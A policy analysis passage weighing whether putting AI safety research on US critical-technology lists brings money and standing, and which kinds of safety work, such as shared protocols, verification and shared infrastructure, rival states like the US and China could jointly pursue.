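People who want AI safety research on the lists argue that listing it brings money and standing. An interpretability researcher, for example, can tell a funder that the White House considers the subject critical to national security. Listing it may also win over politicians who would oppose anything that sounds like regulation. Opponents argue that listing it ties safety to national advantage and narrows the subject to what soldiers and intelligence officers need. They also expect it to make cooperation with other countries harder.

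The evidence that listing AI safety research brings it more money is weak. American lists have named safety work since 2022, yet the government's main testing body gets $10 million a year. Britain's list does not mention safety, but Britain spends about eight times as much on its own testing body. The timing is also weak evidence, because agencies were already using the wording on interpretability and control before it reached the American list, and the latest research priorities memo had dropped it.

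The claim about standing is more plausible. In a single year the same phrase appeared in the Action Plan, a research priorities memo and an NSF budget request, and a Republican congressman sponsored the bill to protect the testing centre. The national security argument was probably the main reason for this, and the list merely repeated it. But the repetition helps applicants somewhat, because reviewers at different agencies will recognise the phrase.

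The opponents are right that the subject has narrowed. The 2026 entries leave little room for work on bias or responsible use, and the White House justified its interest in interpretability mainly on security grounds. The list probably did not cause this, because the British institute also gave up work on bias in 2025 without any change to the British list. Both governments had decided to study security threats rather than social harms.

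Research funded for a narrow purpose can still be broadly useful. A method that shows why a targeting system mistook a bus for a missile launcher might also show why a medical system missed a tumour. Interpretability and robustness research can carry over in this way because the methods are general. But neither the list nor the security argument offers much support for studying how chatbots affect lonely teenagers.

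### Cooperation between rivals

Rivals can share some kinds of AI safety work at much lower risk than others. Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider four ways a joint project could backfire. It could advance the most capable AI systems everywhere, help the rival more than one's own side, expose other sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm. They assess four areas of safety work for these risks.

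Shared protocols are best suited to cooperation. These are agreed procedures and standards for tasks such as testing a model or reporting an accident. They mostly rely on widely known information, and the parties can avoid subjects that touch on national secrets.

Verification means checking that another country is keeping a promise, such as not training models above a certain size. Bucknall and colleagues rate the danger of exposing secrets or enabling harm as minimal to moderate. Devices built into chips to report how the chips are used might require a country to reveal details of its hardware, and a rival that helped design the devices could hide a backdoor in them to fake compliance. Researchers are working on methods that do not require knowing the details of the AI system or its computers.

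Shared infrastructure is riskier because a computer intended for safety research can also train weapons systems. Sharing a general method for building evaluation benchmarks carries little risk, but a good test for biological or cyber weapons may contain the knowledge that governments want to keep from each other.

The United States listed interpretability and adversarial robustness, but neither is among the four areas. Interpretability might fail the first two tests, since a team that understands a model better may also be able to improve it. Verification does better on the tests, but no AI subfield on the American list covers it. The nearest is the authentication of AI agents, which concerns the identity of software, not the conduct of states. The American entries are therefore a poor guide to what the country could safely share with a rival, as officials were listing technologies in which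 they wanted to lead.

The strategy around the list leaves some room for agreements. The White House accepted that "cooperative mutual restraint" can serve American interests and gave the bans on biological and chemical weapons as examples. It did not mention AI in that passage, but it asked agencies to assess where restraint over emerging technologies would make sense.

The United States and China have since taken a small step toward cooperation on AI. In September 2026, a month after the strategy came out, the American government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. When the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account of the meeting, AI should always remain under human control. Listing AI as a field of competition did not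 stop the two governments from talking. An incident channel is a shared protocol, the kind of cooperation that Bucknall and colleagues consider least risky, and neither side has to show the other its models, tests or code.
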